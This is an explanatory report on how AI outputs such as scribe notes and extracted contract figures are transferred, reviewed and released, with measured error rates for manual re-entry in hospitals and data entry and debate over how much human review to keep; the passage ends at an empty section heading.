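# Human Review and Manual Re-entry at the Final Step of AI-Assisted Work

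## From AI output to finished work: the steps in between

Organisations use AI systems to draft clinical notes, extract figures from contracts, propose payments and write software. These outputs do not take effect on their own. A draft note joins the patient's record when a clinician signs it, a proposed payment is made when a person or program sends it, and new code reaches users after a developer merges it into the shared version. The *final step* of AI-assisted work is everything between the output and the moment it takes effect. It can include *transfer*, which moves the output into the system that will use it; *review*, in which a person judges whether it is right; and *release*, the act that makes it take effect, such as signing, sending, paying or merging.

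People still do much of the work between AI output and the finished product by hand. They can catch the machine's mistakes, but they can also mistype a figure, approve a page without reading it, or let a queue build up, so it is not obvious how much of the final step people should keep.

### Following a fee and a glucose reading

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had language models extract twelve defined fields from investment fund offering documents, such as the management fee, the yearly percentage a fund charges its investors. The models entered the values into a fixed schema, a form with one named slot for each value. A field counted as right only if it matched the answer key exactly, apart from differences in how a currency or percentage was written.

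That test covers only production. Suppose the model returns a fee of 1.5%. A clerk or a software interface still has to enter the figure into the accounting system that will calculate the charge. A reviewer checks it against the relevant clause of the offering document. A manager then releases it by approving the fund's record, and the fee takes effect when the next accounting run deducts money from the investors.

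The management fee in the accounting system may be wrong because the model extracted the performance fee instead, or because the clerk typed 15 instead of 1.5. Comparing the accounting system with the model's output would reveal the clerk's error but not the model's. To find the model's error, someone has to check the offering document.

A bedside blood glucose reading involves no AI, but it passes through the same kind of steps as AI output, and researchers have documented those steps closely. *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* (Sowan, Vera and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,049 readings from a surgical trauma intensive care unit in the United States. A physician ordered the test, a nurse told a technician, and the technician took the reading with a meter and wrote it in a paper log. The nurse got the number from the log, the meter's memory or the technician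 by word of mouth, and typed it into the vital-signs flow sheet, a table in the electronic record. The nurse then followed a protocol for repeating critical values, informing the physician, and giving insulin or adjusting the drip.

Software also transferred the reading. When the technician docked the meter, the value uploaded to the laboratory flow sheet, another part of the same electronic record. The two flow sheets were not linked, and the upload happened eight hours after the test on average. By then the nurse had normally acted on a number that somebody had copied by hand.

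The Royal Melbourne Hospital also kept two parallel records for a while. In September 2019 it introduced networked meters that uploaded every reading automatically, but its electronic health record didn't arrive until August 2020. In between, nurses kept writing readings on paper charts, and clinicians treated patients from those charts. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared each handwritten value from this period with the meter's own. In both hospitals, an accurate electronic copy existed but did little for the patient at the time. A transfer finishes the work only if the data reaches the system people act on before they act.

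### Copying and judging

In *manual re-entry*, a person retypes or pastes an output from one system into another, and does the job perfectly if the two match. Review also requires judging whether the original is right, because a perfect copy repeats any errors in it. For example, Shewade, Vidhubala and colleagues (2017), in *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*, describe a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Two operators independently typed each paper questionnaire, and the team then compared the two versions and corrected the mismatches. Even so, 138 of the survey's 111,363 individual records still held contradictory answers, such as a "no" to current tobacco use beside a "yes" for a particular product. The researchers attribute these contradictions to the interviews, since the typists had accurately copied the questionnaires.

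Software can take over either the copying or the judging without the other. Gottumukkala (2023), in *Design, Development, and Evaluation of an Automated Solution for Electronic Information Exchange*, built a link between a hospital and a long-term care facility whose record systems did not communicate. Before the link, a paper discharge summary travelled with the patient and staff retyped its contents. Afterwards, the medication list arrived electronically in a holding area, where a clinician checked each item and either added it to the chart or discarded it. Allergy data has a simpler structure, with few variables, and the design allows software to add it to the chart directly. Gottumukkala did not measure what share of the data needed a clinician's review.

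Output can also need manual re-entry without needing review. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes software that decides, for each field it extracts from a document, whether to accept it or send it to review. A firm with no link to its accounting system would still need someone to type in the accepted values. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, also treats the two steps separately. It calls for integration with the patient record and, under a separate heading, for users to review and approve outputs before any further action.

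Other writers do not separate review from re-entry. Bhasker (2026), in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, an essay on Carleton University's website, uses the old industry term "swivel chair" work, in which a person turns from one screen to another to carry information between systems that cannot exchange it. Companies spent decades replacing these workers with programming interfaces and with robotic process automation, which is software that operates other programs through their screens. Bhasker argues that AI with a human in the loop brings this work back with a worse mismatch in speed, because people must still validate the thousands of recommendations a system produces each hour.

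The point about volume holds for both copying and judging, since both take time for each item. The comparison does not extend to the remedy, because an interface can replace a clerk who moves a fee between two screens but not a reviewer who judges whether the fee is right. Bhasker's definition of swivel-chair work includes triage, prioritisation and classification as well as data transfer, which makes the return of human review look like the return of retyping. The essay is an opinion piece without measurements. Its claim that human review merely relocates AI error depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) may lower that number.

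### Four arrangements

Once copying and judging are separate, most final steps fit one of four patterns.

| Arrangement | Who judges the output before it takes effect | How it reaches the receiving system |
|---|---|---|
| Review then re-entry | A person, every time | A person retypes or pastes it |
| Review then direct transfer | A person, every time | Software carries it |
| Selective release | A rule or score releases some outputs; a person judges the rest | Usually software |
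| Automatic release with later audit | Nobody; a person checks a sample afterwards | Software |

AI scribes, the note-drafting products that NHS England's guidance covers, come in both of the fully reviewed forms. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six of them for primary care in Canada. Four required users to switch between the scribe and the medical record and paste the note across. Two of those four were also the most closely integrated of the six, able to exchange schedules and patient details with the record. A product that its vendor calls "integrated" may therefore still require users to transfer the finished note by hand. Pasting prevents mistyped digits but not every transfer problem. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* analysed online posts in which clinicians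 complained that notes were split into sections they had to copy one at a time, and that formatting broke when they pasted them.

At Stanford Health Care, clinicians don't need to paste the draft into the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a scribe that fills in four sections of the physician's note within minutes of the end of the recording. A further section documents that the clinician has reviewed the text. Although the transfer comes before the review, the arrangement still counts as "review then direct transfer" because nobody retypes the note and a clinician reviews the draft before it is used.

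Selective release needs a way to sort outputs. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, the software gives each field a confidence between 0 and 1 and, where it can find one, a location in the source document. The aim is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among them at or below a chosen limit. Each remaining field is an *exception*, an output held back for a person. Ahuja treats the same sorting as a reviewer's budget, with the reviewer starting at the items with the lowest confidence and stopping where the rest are safe enough to skip. If a tool states no confidence, the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything and must inspect all of its output.

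The finished work can have a higher error rate than the limit set for fields the software accepts. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 fields, the software accepts 800, of which 8 are wrong, which meets a limit of 1%. The other 200 go to a reviewer. If 40 of those are wrong and the reviewer corrects 30, 10 errors remain, which brings the total to 18, or 1.8%. The final error rate depends on the sorting rule and the reviewer, and any retyping would add more errors.

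When AI output is released automatically and audited later, people check it only after it has taken effect. Bhasker lists the usual forms of audit as statistical sampling, spot checks, compliance verification and monitoring for drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves. These audits can show how often the system errs and prompt a repair, but they cannot stop a payment already sent or a dose already given.

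### Why re-entry persists

People still retype outputs that software could transfer, most often because the two systems were never built to connect. In Gottumukkala's project, the hospital's record system was Epic and the care facility's was PointClickCare, which follow different standards for exchanging data. The link between them had to detect a discharge, search for the patient in the other system, create a provisional record if it found none, request the medications, and then submit them one at a time because the receiving interface accepted only one per call. Each step needed design and testing, even though the project connected only one pair of products and the pilot covered only one type of data.

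Interfaces therefore cost money, which is often unavailable when it is needed. Hazara and colleagues name cost and system integration as the remaining barriers for many hospitals that want their meters to write straight into the record. The guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, from British diabetes specialists, recommends this connection because manual transcription raises the risk of error, but the recommendation comes with no funding. The Tamil Nadu survey had the same problem on a small scale. Its whole data-entry operation cost less than 18,000 US dollars. Tablets could have captured the answers during the interviews and eliminated the typing, but the full sum was neither available nor assured when the work began, so the team used paper and paid people to type.

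Outages make manual re-entry necessary even where data normally transfers directly. In interviews for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, hospital staff described writing on paper while the system was slow or down for an update, then transferring all of it afterwards, often after their regular shift had ended. A hospital that automates its transfers still needs people who can do them by hand when an outage has already disrupted work.

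Some items also drop out of the automated process when the system is working normally. Networked glucose meters file each reading by patient number. *Glucometrics utilisation in an urban teaching hospital in ireland* had to discard readings as invalid when staff had entered no number or the wrong one, or when the system did not recognise the number because nobody had yet admitted the patient to that ward on the computer. Gottumukkala's link also depended on matching records, and when it found no matching patient, a user had to confirm the provisional record or merge it with an existing one. Automation thus leaves people with fewer items to handle than before, but these are the awkward cases.

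### What an error rate counts

Arguments about the final step rely heavily on error rates, but the same set of mistakes can produce very different percentages depending on how the rate is calculated. The Society for Clinical Data Management's definition takes the errors that checkers find and divides them by how many values they looked at. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adopted that definition for its review and found published rates in several other forms, including raw counts, errors per record and errors per 10,000 fields.

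The Tamil Nadu survey reported error rates per record and per field for the same data. On average, 24% of individual records contained a typing error, but only 0.7% of fields did. Each of these records had 160 fields, and one wrong field made the whole record count as faulty. For the household questionnaire, which had 17 fields, the rates were 4% and 0.5%.

Error rates per field and per record cannot be converted into each other without knowing how the errors cluster. If errors struck fields independently, each with probability *p*, the share of records of *n* fields with at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 0.7% and 160 fields, the formula gives about 67%, nearly three times what the survey found, so the errors must have clustered. In Thanjavur district, 11% of individual records were faulty and 6% of all fields were wrong, which implies that a faulty record there had errors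 in roughly half of its fields.

The right unit for an error rate depends on what the rate is for. Hoa, Sokun and colleagues (2012), in *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture*, measured double entry of tuberculosis registers and found errors in 39.0% of records from Viet Nam but 2.1% of fields. They use the field rate to measure typing quality and the record rate as a guide to correction work, because someone has to find and reopen each faulty record however many errors it holds. The field rate includes some mistakes more than once. The software calculated two further date fields from every day, month and year, so one mistyped day registered as three errors.

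Assessing clinical harm requires another denominator. In the intensive care unit that Sowan and colleagues studied, nurses made 242 errors in the vital-signs flow sheet, an error rate of 8.11% for the 2,985 readings they typed. That averages about one error per patient across 234 patients, but only 63 of them had any errors. These figures exclude the 2,064 readings that nobody typed into the flow sheet, because a missing entry has no value that could be wrong. Hazara and colleagues also count omissions separately from wrong values, which matters most for their ketone tests (ketones are acids that build up in the blood when insulin runs short). Nurses miscopied 18 results, which is 8% of the 225 they wrote down but under 5% of the 378 the meters recorded.

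Researchers also differ over what counts as a mistake. Sowan and colleagues counted any discrepancy in a glucose value, however small. Hazara and colleagues accepted a handwritten time if it was within five minutes of the meter's. Some of the studies in Garza and colleagues' review accepted dates several days off, and some left empty fields out of the total. These rules alone can change the measured error rate by a factor of two or more.

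AI systems raise the same difficulty. Ahuja's standard for production use requires at least 99% of individual elements to be correct. At 99%, and again assuming independent errors, about one in nine twelve-field documents would still contain an error. A vendor's accuracy per field and a hospital's typing errors per record may both be reported correctly, but comparing them directly doesn't show whether the machine or the typist is more reliable.

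## Three views of who should finish the work

Doctors' organisations generally want a person to approve an AI system's output before it affects a patient. Some researchers think the manual step is itself a danger, because people copy inaccurately and lose concentration when they check a machine's work. Drug-safety specialists have proposed dividing the work so that people spend their time on the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do harm. Almost everyone who holds one of these views allows exceptions.

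### A person should finish

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets the strictest rule, which it calls "physician-in-the-loop". A licensed physician, not just any user, must review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects a patient's care. The American Medical Association's press release *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, on policies its delegates adopted in June 2026, describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The World Medical Association and its partner bodies for dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists told the World Health Assembly that AI must support the relationship between patient and professional, not replace it.

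These bodies represent the people whose work is at stake, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence. Their reasons carry more weight, and the best documented is that people know things that aren't in the record. Guo, Hu and colleagues (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at University of California, Irvine Health, all of whom used Abridge's AI scribe. The researchers showed them standard examples of edits from earlier studies and asked about the reasons for such edits, both in the examples and in their own practice.

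Some drafts were plainly wrong. When relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room, the scribe sometimes attributed their words to the patient. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy order, because a nurse had come in during the visit. The scribe also misspelt less common medicines, including infusion drugs for chemotherapy. Someone who wasn't at the visit might not notice the transplant error, but the clinician who took the history knows that the spouse had the transplant.

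Other edits corrected the meaning of what the scribe had heard correctly. One clinician prescribed medicines for an overactive bladder, but the draft made them look like an unsuitable treatment for repeated urinary infections. Drafts also listed diagnoses as definite when clinicians had called them possible. A psychiatry participant found the drafted assessments badly lacking because psychiatry involves inferring what patients mean from what they say. A neurosurgeon had to make sure the note stated how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had already tried, since insurers ask for this before approving an operation.

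Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned specialist detail, 25 mentioned billing, legal and evidential requirements, and 26 mentioned professional style. Much of their work at the final step is therefore writing rather than catching errors, and they would still have to do it even if the scribe never misheard anything.

Better software could take over some of that work. The clinicians asked for scribes that tell speakers apart, read the existing chart and use cautious wording by default. Some had started saying aloud what a patient was pointing at so that the recording would include it. Judgements that the clinician never voices are harder to automate. The interviews show why people edit but don't measure how many errors they miss. Most participants were frequent users of one product at one institution.

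A person can also stop an output before it has an irreversible effect. Reversing a refusal of insurance cover, for example, doesn't give a patient back the weeks spent waiting for treatment. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), the American Medical Association opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage decisions, and wants the reviewing physicians to have appropriate expertise. A reviewer without that expertise might not recognise a bad decision.

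Accountability is the remaining reason. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. A clinician who may have to defend a note has a reason to get the wording right. One participant in the Irvine interviews had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case it turned up later. The phrase also gives the next reader a more accurate idea of what the doctor knew.

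Specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, make a similar case for individual judgement. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body that drafts guidance on drug safety, has set up a working group on AI. On its *Working groups* page, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add. The reporting system's strength is that it gathers data so experts can judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction, and CIOMS fears that such automation would compromise this.

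The World Medical Association allows an exception for specific, well-defined tasks, which AI may perform independently if people remain accountable. It also wants to spare physicians unnecessary mental effort. Both points are hard to reconcile with a rule that a physician must review every output. The statement does not list the tasks that qualify, so it is unclear how much of the final step AI could take over.

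### The manual step is the hazard

The argument against manual steps is simplest when the step is copying. Diabetes specialists want glucose meters connected to the record, and hospitals have safety reasons for connecting their prescribing software to other systems. *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* (Heeney, Bouamrane and colleagues, 2023) drew on 54 interviews at nine hospital sites in the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and the Netherlands, and found that patient safety was one of four main motives for making these connections.

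Norway's national programme designed a shared medication list that an emergency doctor can load with one click. Norwegian prescribers can also see which medicines a patient has collected from pharmacies, including any the patient doesn't mention. In the Netherlands, physicians use a national drug database to choose doses, and pharmacists use it to check new medicines against current ones. The database also allows invoices to go directly to insurers. The payments industry has a similar practice called "straight-through processing", in which an instruction goes from order to settlement without anyone re-entering it.

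In the hospital examples, connecting systems improves safety partly by making records more complete, since nobody would retype a patient's whole pharmacy history in an emergency. Heeney and colleagues chose digitally advanced hospitals and recorded why they connected their systems, but did not measure whether harm fell. The doctor still decides what to prescribe when systems are connected. Critics of the manual step need evidence that people are unreliable at judging as well as copying to show that the whole step is hazardous.

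The classic argument about judging comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls handled routine operation and a person watched for trouble. Designers who thought operators unreliable had automated whatever they could, which left operators to monitor the automatic system and do the tasks the designers had not worked out how to automate.

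Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to this kind of monitoring. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual re-entry has the same weakness, because a clerk can retype an AI system's figures without thinking about any of them.

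Operators also lose the skills they need in an emergency. They go long periods without practice, then take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. They may also not know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no time to do this.

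Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator may not be competent to check the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it decides well. The computer can weigh more factors and do it faster, so the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if human judgement was inadequate for those decisions, the human monitor has "an impossible task".

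This argument applies to some kinds of AI-assisted work more than others. A clinician who signs a note attended the visit and can check the draft against memory, but a clerk checking hundreds of extracted fees must open each source document. Frequent mistakes also keep a reviewer alert, so the vigilance problem gets worse as the AI improves and the reviewer finds fewer errors.

Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She recommended alarms for rare events, regular practice at manual control, and automatic systems that fail obviously. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to work at a speed and by methods they could follow, even if this was technically less efficient. She also explored the reverse,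 in which the computer supports a person's decisions with advice, better displays or help when the workload is high.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a related case about government in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents, from proposed and enacted laws to manuals for risk-scoring tools. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the protection the policies promise.

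In the research Green cites, people follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. Explaining the algorithm's output can increase their trust in recommendations that are wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence, including a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a poor tool and to blame someone else when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its operators, and the police chief later blamed a sloppy investigation. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but they had not chosen the technology. He holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible.

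Green argues that courts can make the same mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they exercised their own discretion. It then upheld a sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score that must not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing and so has no purpose.

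Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions of this kind. When a score predicts whether a defendant will commit another offence, the judge has nothing definite to check it against, but a reviewer can check an extracted management fee against the offering document. People may therefore be better at correcting extractions than predictions, although an employer could still blame a reviewer for a tool the reviewer did not choose.

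Like Bainbridge, Green does not argue for simply removing people. He rejects leaving governments to depend on autonomous algorithms and wants "institutional oversight" to replace the current reliance on individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any planned human check works, and obtain public approval. Green also criticizes giving people a right to human review after an automated decision, because those harmed may not know about it and a remedy can take a long time. His work gives good reason to doubt the value of a routine signature but does not show that automatic release would be safer.

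### Dividing the work

If people check poorly when they have to check everything, they might do better with fewer and more important cases. For drug safety, CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by specialists from industry, academia and regulators, recommends that the level of risk determine where, when, how and how much people oversee an AI system. CIOMS therefore accepts that people need not check everything, though it warns against eliminating their contribution.

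Minutes of a June 2025 CIOMS meeting describe the principle as "calibrated human oversight", with people in the loop, on the loop or in command (CIOMS, 2025). *International group proposes best practices for AI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the report's definitions of the first two terms. With a human in the loop, the decision results from an interaction between person and machine. With a human on the loop, the machine reaches a result alone and a person checks it. That definition does not specify whether the check comes before the result takes effect, so "on the loop" could mean full review or a later audit. "In command" usually means that people decide whether and when to use the system.

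The CIOMS report describes a grid from the US Food and Drug Administration for judging the risk. One axis measures how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and the other measures how serious a wrong decision would be. Software that looks for duplicate reports in a very large database will miss some, with little or no effect on patient safety. Missing the signs of a serious new side effect is much rarer, but could be disastrous if many people are taking the drug. Looking for those signs therefore justifies more human attention than looking for duplicates, even if the software is equally accurate at both.

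The amount of review can also change over time. CIOMS suggests that an organisation might start by having people review a high percentage of outputs. If the system performs well on measures chosen in advance, and experts find no problems in samples of its output, the organisation can gradually check outputs less often, in smaller numbers or in less depth. It returns to fuller review if performance drops. For example, if software that identifies serious side effects starts to miss some, people could review every case it has classed as non-serious until they understand the fault.

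An organisation following this approach has to keep sampling the outputs it releases automatically. In the side-effect example, the software has classed the missed cases as non-serious, so a reviewer who sees only the flagged cases would never find them. People also remain vulnerable to automation bias when they review fewer items. CIOMS suggests giving reviewers simulated errors to find in a training environment. Using a training environment avoids a problem Bainbridge identified, that operators would stop trusting a live system if somebody deliberately made it fail more often.

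Some clinicians already divide the work informally. The scribe at Irvine drafted four sections of the note, and clinicians could choose which to use. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often either edited extensively or used only the sections they considered more reliable. This approach requires only that clinicians learn from experience where the software tends to fail, so the software does not have to rate its own confidence.

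Dividing work by type of task requires knowing how much harm a mistake would cause. Selective release of individual outputs makes a stronger assumption, that the system can tell which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of all outputs is wrong, that the system holds back a share *s* of those errors for a person, and that the person notices and corrects a share *c* of the errors held back. If the reviewer introduces no new errors, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *sc*). If a person instead reviews every output and corrects a share *d* of all errors, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *d*). Selective release is more accurate only if *sc* is greater than *d*.

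In the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 fields, the 200 that the software held back included 40 of the 48 errors, and the reviewer corrected 30. To do better, someone reviewing all 1,000 fields would have to correct more than 30 of the 48 errors, or 62.5%. If the software had picked its 200 fields at random, they would have contained only about ten errors, and even a perfect reviewer would have left the other 38 in place.

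Selective release can therefore match or beat full review if the system concentrates most of the errors in a small group and the reviewer checks that group more carefully. Some errors may be hard to concentrate this way. For example, the note that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's was wrong but medically plausible. CIOMS warns that generative AI can produce false statements that are coherent and convincing. A system may release such errors without review if its confidence mainly reflects how clear the recording was or how natural the sentence sounds.

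Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A reviewer who sees only exceptions gets fewer reminders of what a normal case looks like. Exceptions also take longer on average, so a system that releases 80% of outputs automatically may save much less than 80% of the reviewer's time.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about how many errors manual re-entry adds. If people retype accurately, connecting two systems will mainly save time and make records more complete. If they make many mistakes, even people who insist on human review have a reason to stop the retyping. The World Medical Association's rule requires a physician to review the output but not to type it.

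People who want a person to approve every output have the most reason to care how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch few, their signatures do more to assign responsibility than to protect patients. Green's criticism would be weaker if reviewers caught many, at least for tasks where they can look up the right answer.

Checking also takes work, and CIOMS notes that a poor AI system can create more manual work than it saves. An organisation that automates also has to pay for testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards. Selective release is attractive where review is expensive, but its safety depends on whether systems can identify the outputs that need human review.

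Average error rates also don't measure how failures spread. A clerk who mistypes a fee usually damages one record, while a faulty interface can put the same mistake into every record it handles until somebody notices. An automated step could therefore make fewer errors in a typical month and still cause more harm over several years. People can also repeat a mistake if they all follow the same incorrect instruction, so the comparison depends on how quickly people notice each kind of failure.

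Better measurements would not settle who should be responsible for the result. The World Medical Association gives the physician final responsibility for care, but wants legal liability shared with developers and healthcare organisations according to their roles. Green puts more of the responsibility on the leaders who choose a system and decide how people will use it. These positions are compatible if the reviewer is responsible for checking the output with reasonable care, and the organisation for choosing the tool and giving the reviewer enough time and information to do the check.

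## Errors that manual re-entry adds

A person who retypes an output may type a wrong digit, drop a zero, or put the right value in the wrong record. They may also leave a value out, which is hard to notice later because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If they enter a value late, they may have to guess the time. If a second person then copies the entry, they can repeat the first mistake and add another.

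American malpractice cases show how much harm such slips can do. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital patient who received 150 milligrams of a seizure drug instead of 1,500 and had a seizure that caused permanent neurological damage. In another case, a 91-year-old man died after receiving a high dose of an antipsychotic meant for a different patient.

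Hospitals and clinical trials have measured how often people make these mistakes, which lawsuits don't show. The measurements come from instrument readings and paper forms rather than AI output, but typing a number is much the same task whatever produced it, so the results give a reasonable idea of how many errors retyping AI output would add.

### Glucose readings in Melbourne

The Royal Melbourne Hospital's paper charts can be compared unusually cleanly with the original readings because the meters stored every one. Hazara and colleagues compared the two records for 250 admissions in October and November 2019. They paired a chart entry with a meter reading if the value and time both matched, or if one matched and the entry was in the right place in the sequence. An endocrinologist examined the remaining doubtful cases.

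The meters stored 4,391 glucose readings. Nurses left 325 of them (7.4%) off the chart and wrote a wrong value for 558 (13%). Of the wrong values, 302 were off by at least 0.4 mmol/L, more than meter variation could explain near the threshold for low blood sugar. About 7% of all readings therefore reached the chart with an error that might have affected treatment.

Nurses recorded times even less accurately. The time they wrote was off by more than five minutes for 1,570 readings (36%), and they wrote no time for another 329. For 524 readings, the time was off by more than 15 minutes, which is roughly how long rapid-acting insulin takes to start working. A doctor using the chart could mistake a reading taken before an injection for one taken after it. Hazara and colleagues suggest that nurses often had to fill in the chart later because another team was using it, but did not measure the delay.

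The share of readings with a potentially significant error ranged from 5.1% on surgical wards to 8.1% on subacute wards, and the wards' overall error patterns did not differ significantly. The charts were no more accurate for patients who had been taking insulin before admission, for whom a wrong reading could matter a great deal.

Some of the gaps in the charts may have been deliberate. Nurses left out 153 of the 378 ketone results (41%), all of them normal. Nearly all came from tests done while the patient's glucose was high. A nurse may have tested for ketones as a precaution, seen that there was no problem and decided not to write it down. Automatic transfer would have removed this judgement about what the chart needs. But without a record, the next clinician cannot tell whether the result was normal or the test was never done.

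### Two copying stages in intensive care

Hazara and colleagues did not trace whether wrong readings led to wrong treatment. Sowan and colleagues did, in the American intensive care unit where technicians wrote readings in a paper log and nurses typed them into an electronic flow sheet. The technicians' log had errors in 98 of its 4,441 readings (2.2%), and the nurses' flow sheet had errors in 8.1% of its readings. Another 608 readings (12%) were missing from the log, and 41% were missing from the flow sheet.

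If two people copy values in sequence, with the second always working from the first copy, and they make errors independently at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, about 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of the final values will be wrong. The intensive care unit did not fully follow this pattern, since nurses did not always work from the log. Both the log and the flow sheet were wrong for 43 readings. Independent errors at the measured rates would have produced only about five such cases, so nurses probably copied some of the technicians' mistakes.

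However, most of the flow sheet's 242 errors did not begin in the paper log, which was either right or blank in 199 cases. Removing the log would have eliminated one source of error but left a larger one, the nurses' own typing.

Most of the errors were small. The middle half of those in the flow sheet lay between 3 mg/dL too low and 4 mg/dL too high, but the largest were 110 too low and 80 too high. Sowan and colleagues compared the insulin each patient received with the dose the protocol required for the true reading, and found 30 wrong doses, affecting 25 of the 234 patients. These ranged from 10 units too little to 3 units too much. About one wrong reading in ten led to a wrong dose, though the study did not measure whether the patients came to harm.

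The researchers also found 40 readings that staff had entered after the patient's discharge date. Either somebody made the entry very late, or the date or the patient was wrong. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the errors in general, since error rates did not differ significantly between the day and night shifts.

The lower error rate in intensive care may reflect working conditions. Hazara and colleagues point out that intensive care nurses look after only one or two patients and face fewer distractions than nurses on a general ward. They also cite an outpatient clinic where nurses typed glucose results into the electronic record and got 3.7% wrong.

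### Typing from forms

People copy much more accurately when they work from a complete form at a desk. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from clinical research papers published between 1978 and 2008. They found that 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed a structured form into a database, and 0.14% when two people typed it independently and a third resolved their differences.

Garza and colleagues also report an error rate of 6.57% for medical record abstraction, in which a person reads a patient's chart, finds the required facts and records them. Most of that work is searching and interpreting, so the rate is more useful as a benchmark for an AI system that extracts facts from documents than as an estimate of typing errors. The single-entry rate is a better guide to how many errors retyping the system's output would add.

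Error rates for single entry varied widely around these averages, from 0.04% to 6.5% of fields across the studies. Few of the papers compared methods under controlled conditions, and most reported only the error rate in their own data. Researchers with poor data have less reason to publish such a figure, so the true averages may be higher. The review stops at 2008 because trials then began using web-based data entry systems, many of which flag an implausible value as soon as someone types it.

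A study in a Hong Kong laboratory shows how accurate careful copying can be. Lam, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, followed 787 semen analyses, in which technicians count cells by hand. One technician wrote the results on paper and later typed them into the laboratory's computer, while another entered the same results directly into a tablet. A video of the counter's display recorded the correct numbers.

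The paper route had errors in 0.07% of entries in the first phase and 0.05% in the second. The tablet route's error rate was higher at first, at 0.17%, because the technicians were still learning to use the tablet. After they had practised and the laboratory had improved the forms, the tablet route had one error in 18,752 entries. The tablet warned users if percentages that should total 100 did not, and it calculated concentrations for them. The study involved only two technicians, who may have been especially careful because they knew the researchers were checking their work.

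| Setting | How the value travelled | Values wrong | Values missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne wards | Meter to paper chart | 13% of all readings | 7.4% |
| US intensive care | Meter to paper log | 2.2% of those written | 12% |
| US intensive care | Log, meter or word of mouth to electronic flow sheet | 8.1% of those typed | 41% |
| Clinical research, pooled | Form to database, one typist | 0.29% of fields | Rules varied between studies |
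| Clinical research, pooled | Form to database, two typists | 0.14% of fields | Rules varied between studies |
| Hong Kong laboratory | Counter to paper to computer | 0.05–0.07% of entries | Included in errors |
| Hong Kong laboratory | Counter to tablet | 0.17%, later 0.01% of entries | Included in errors |

There is therefore no single error rate for manual re-entry. The highest rate in the table is about 1,000 times the lowest. Different counting rules and working conditions each explain part of this gap. Nurses on the wards did their copying in between other tasks, sometimes without the chart in front of them, while data-entry staff had the source and the form side by side. An organisation that wants to know how many errors retyping adds should measure its own staff under normal working conditions.

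### From fields to finished records

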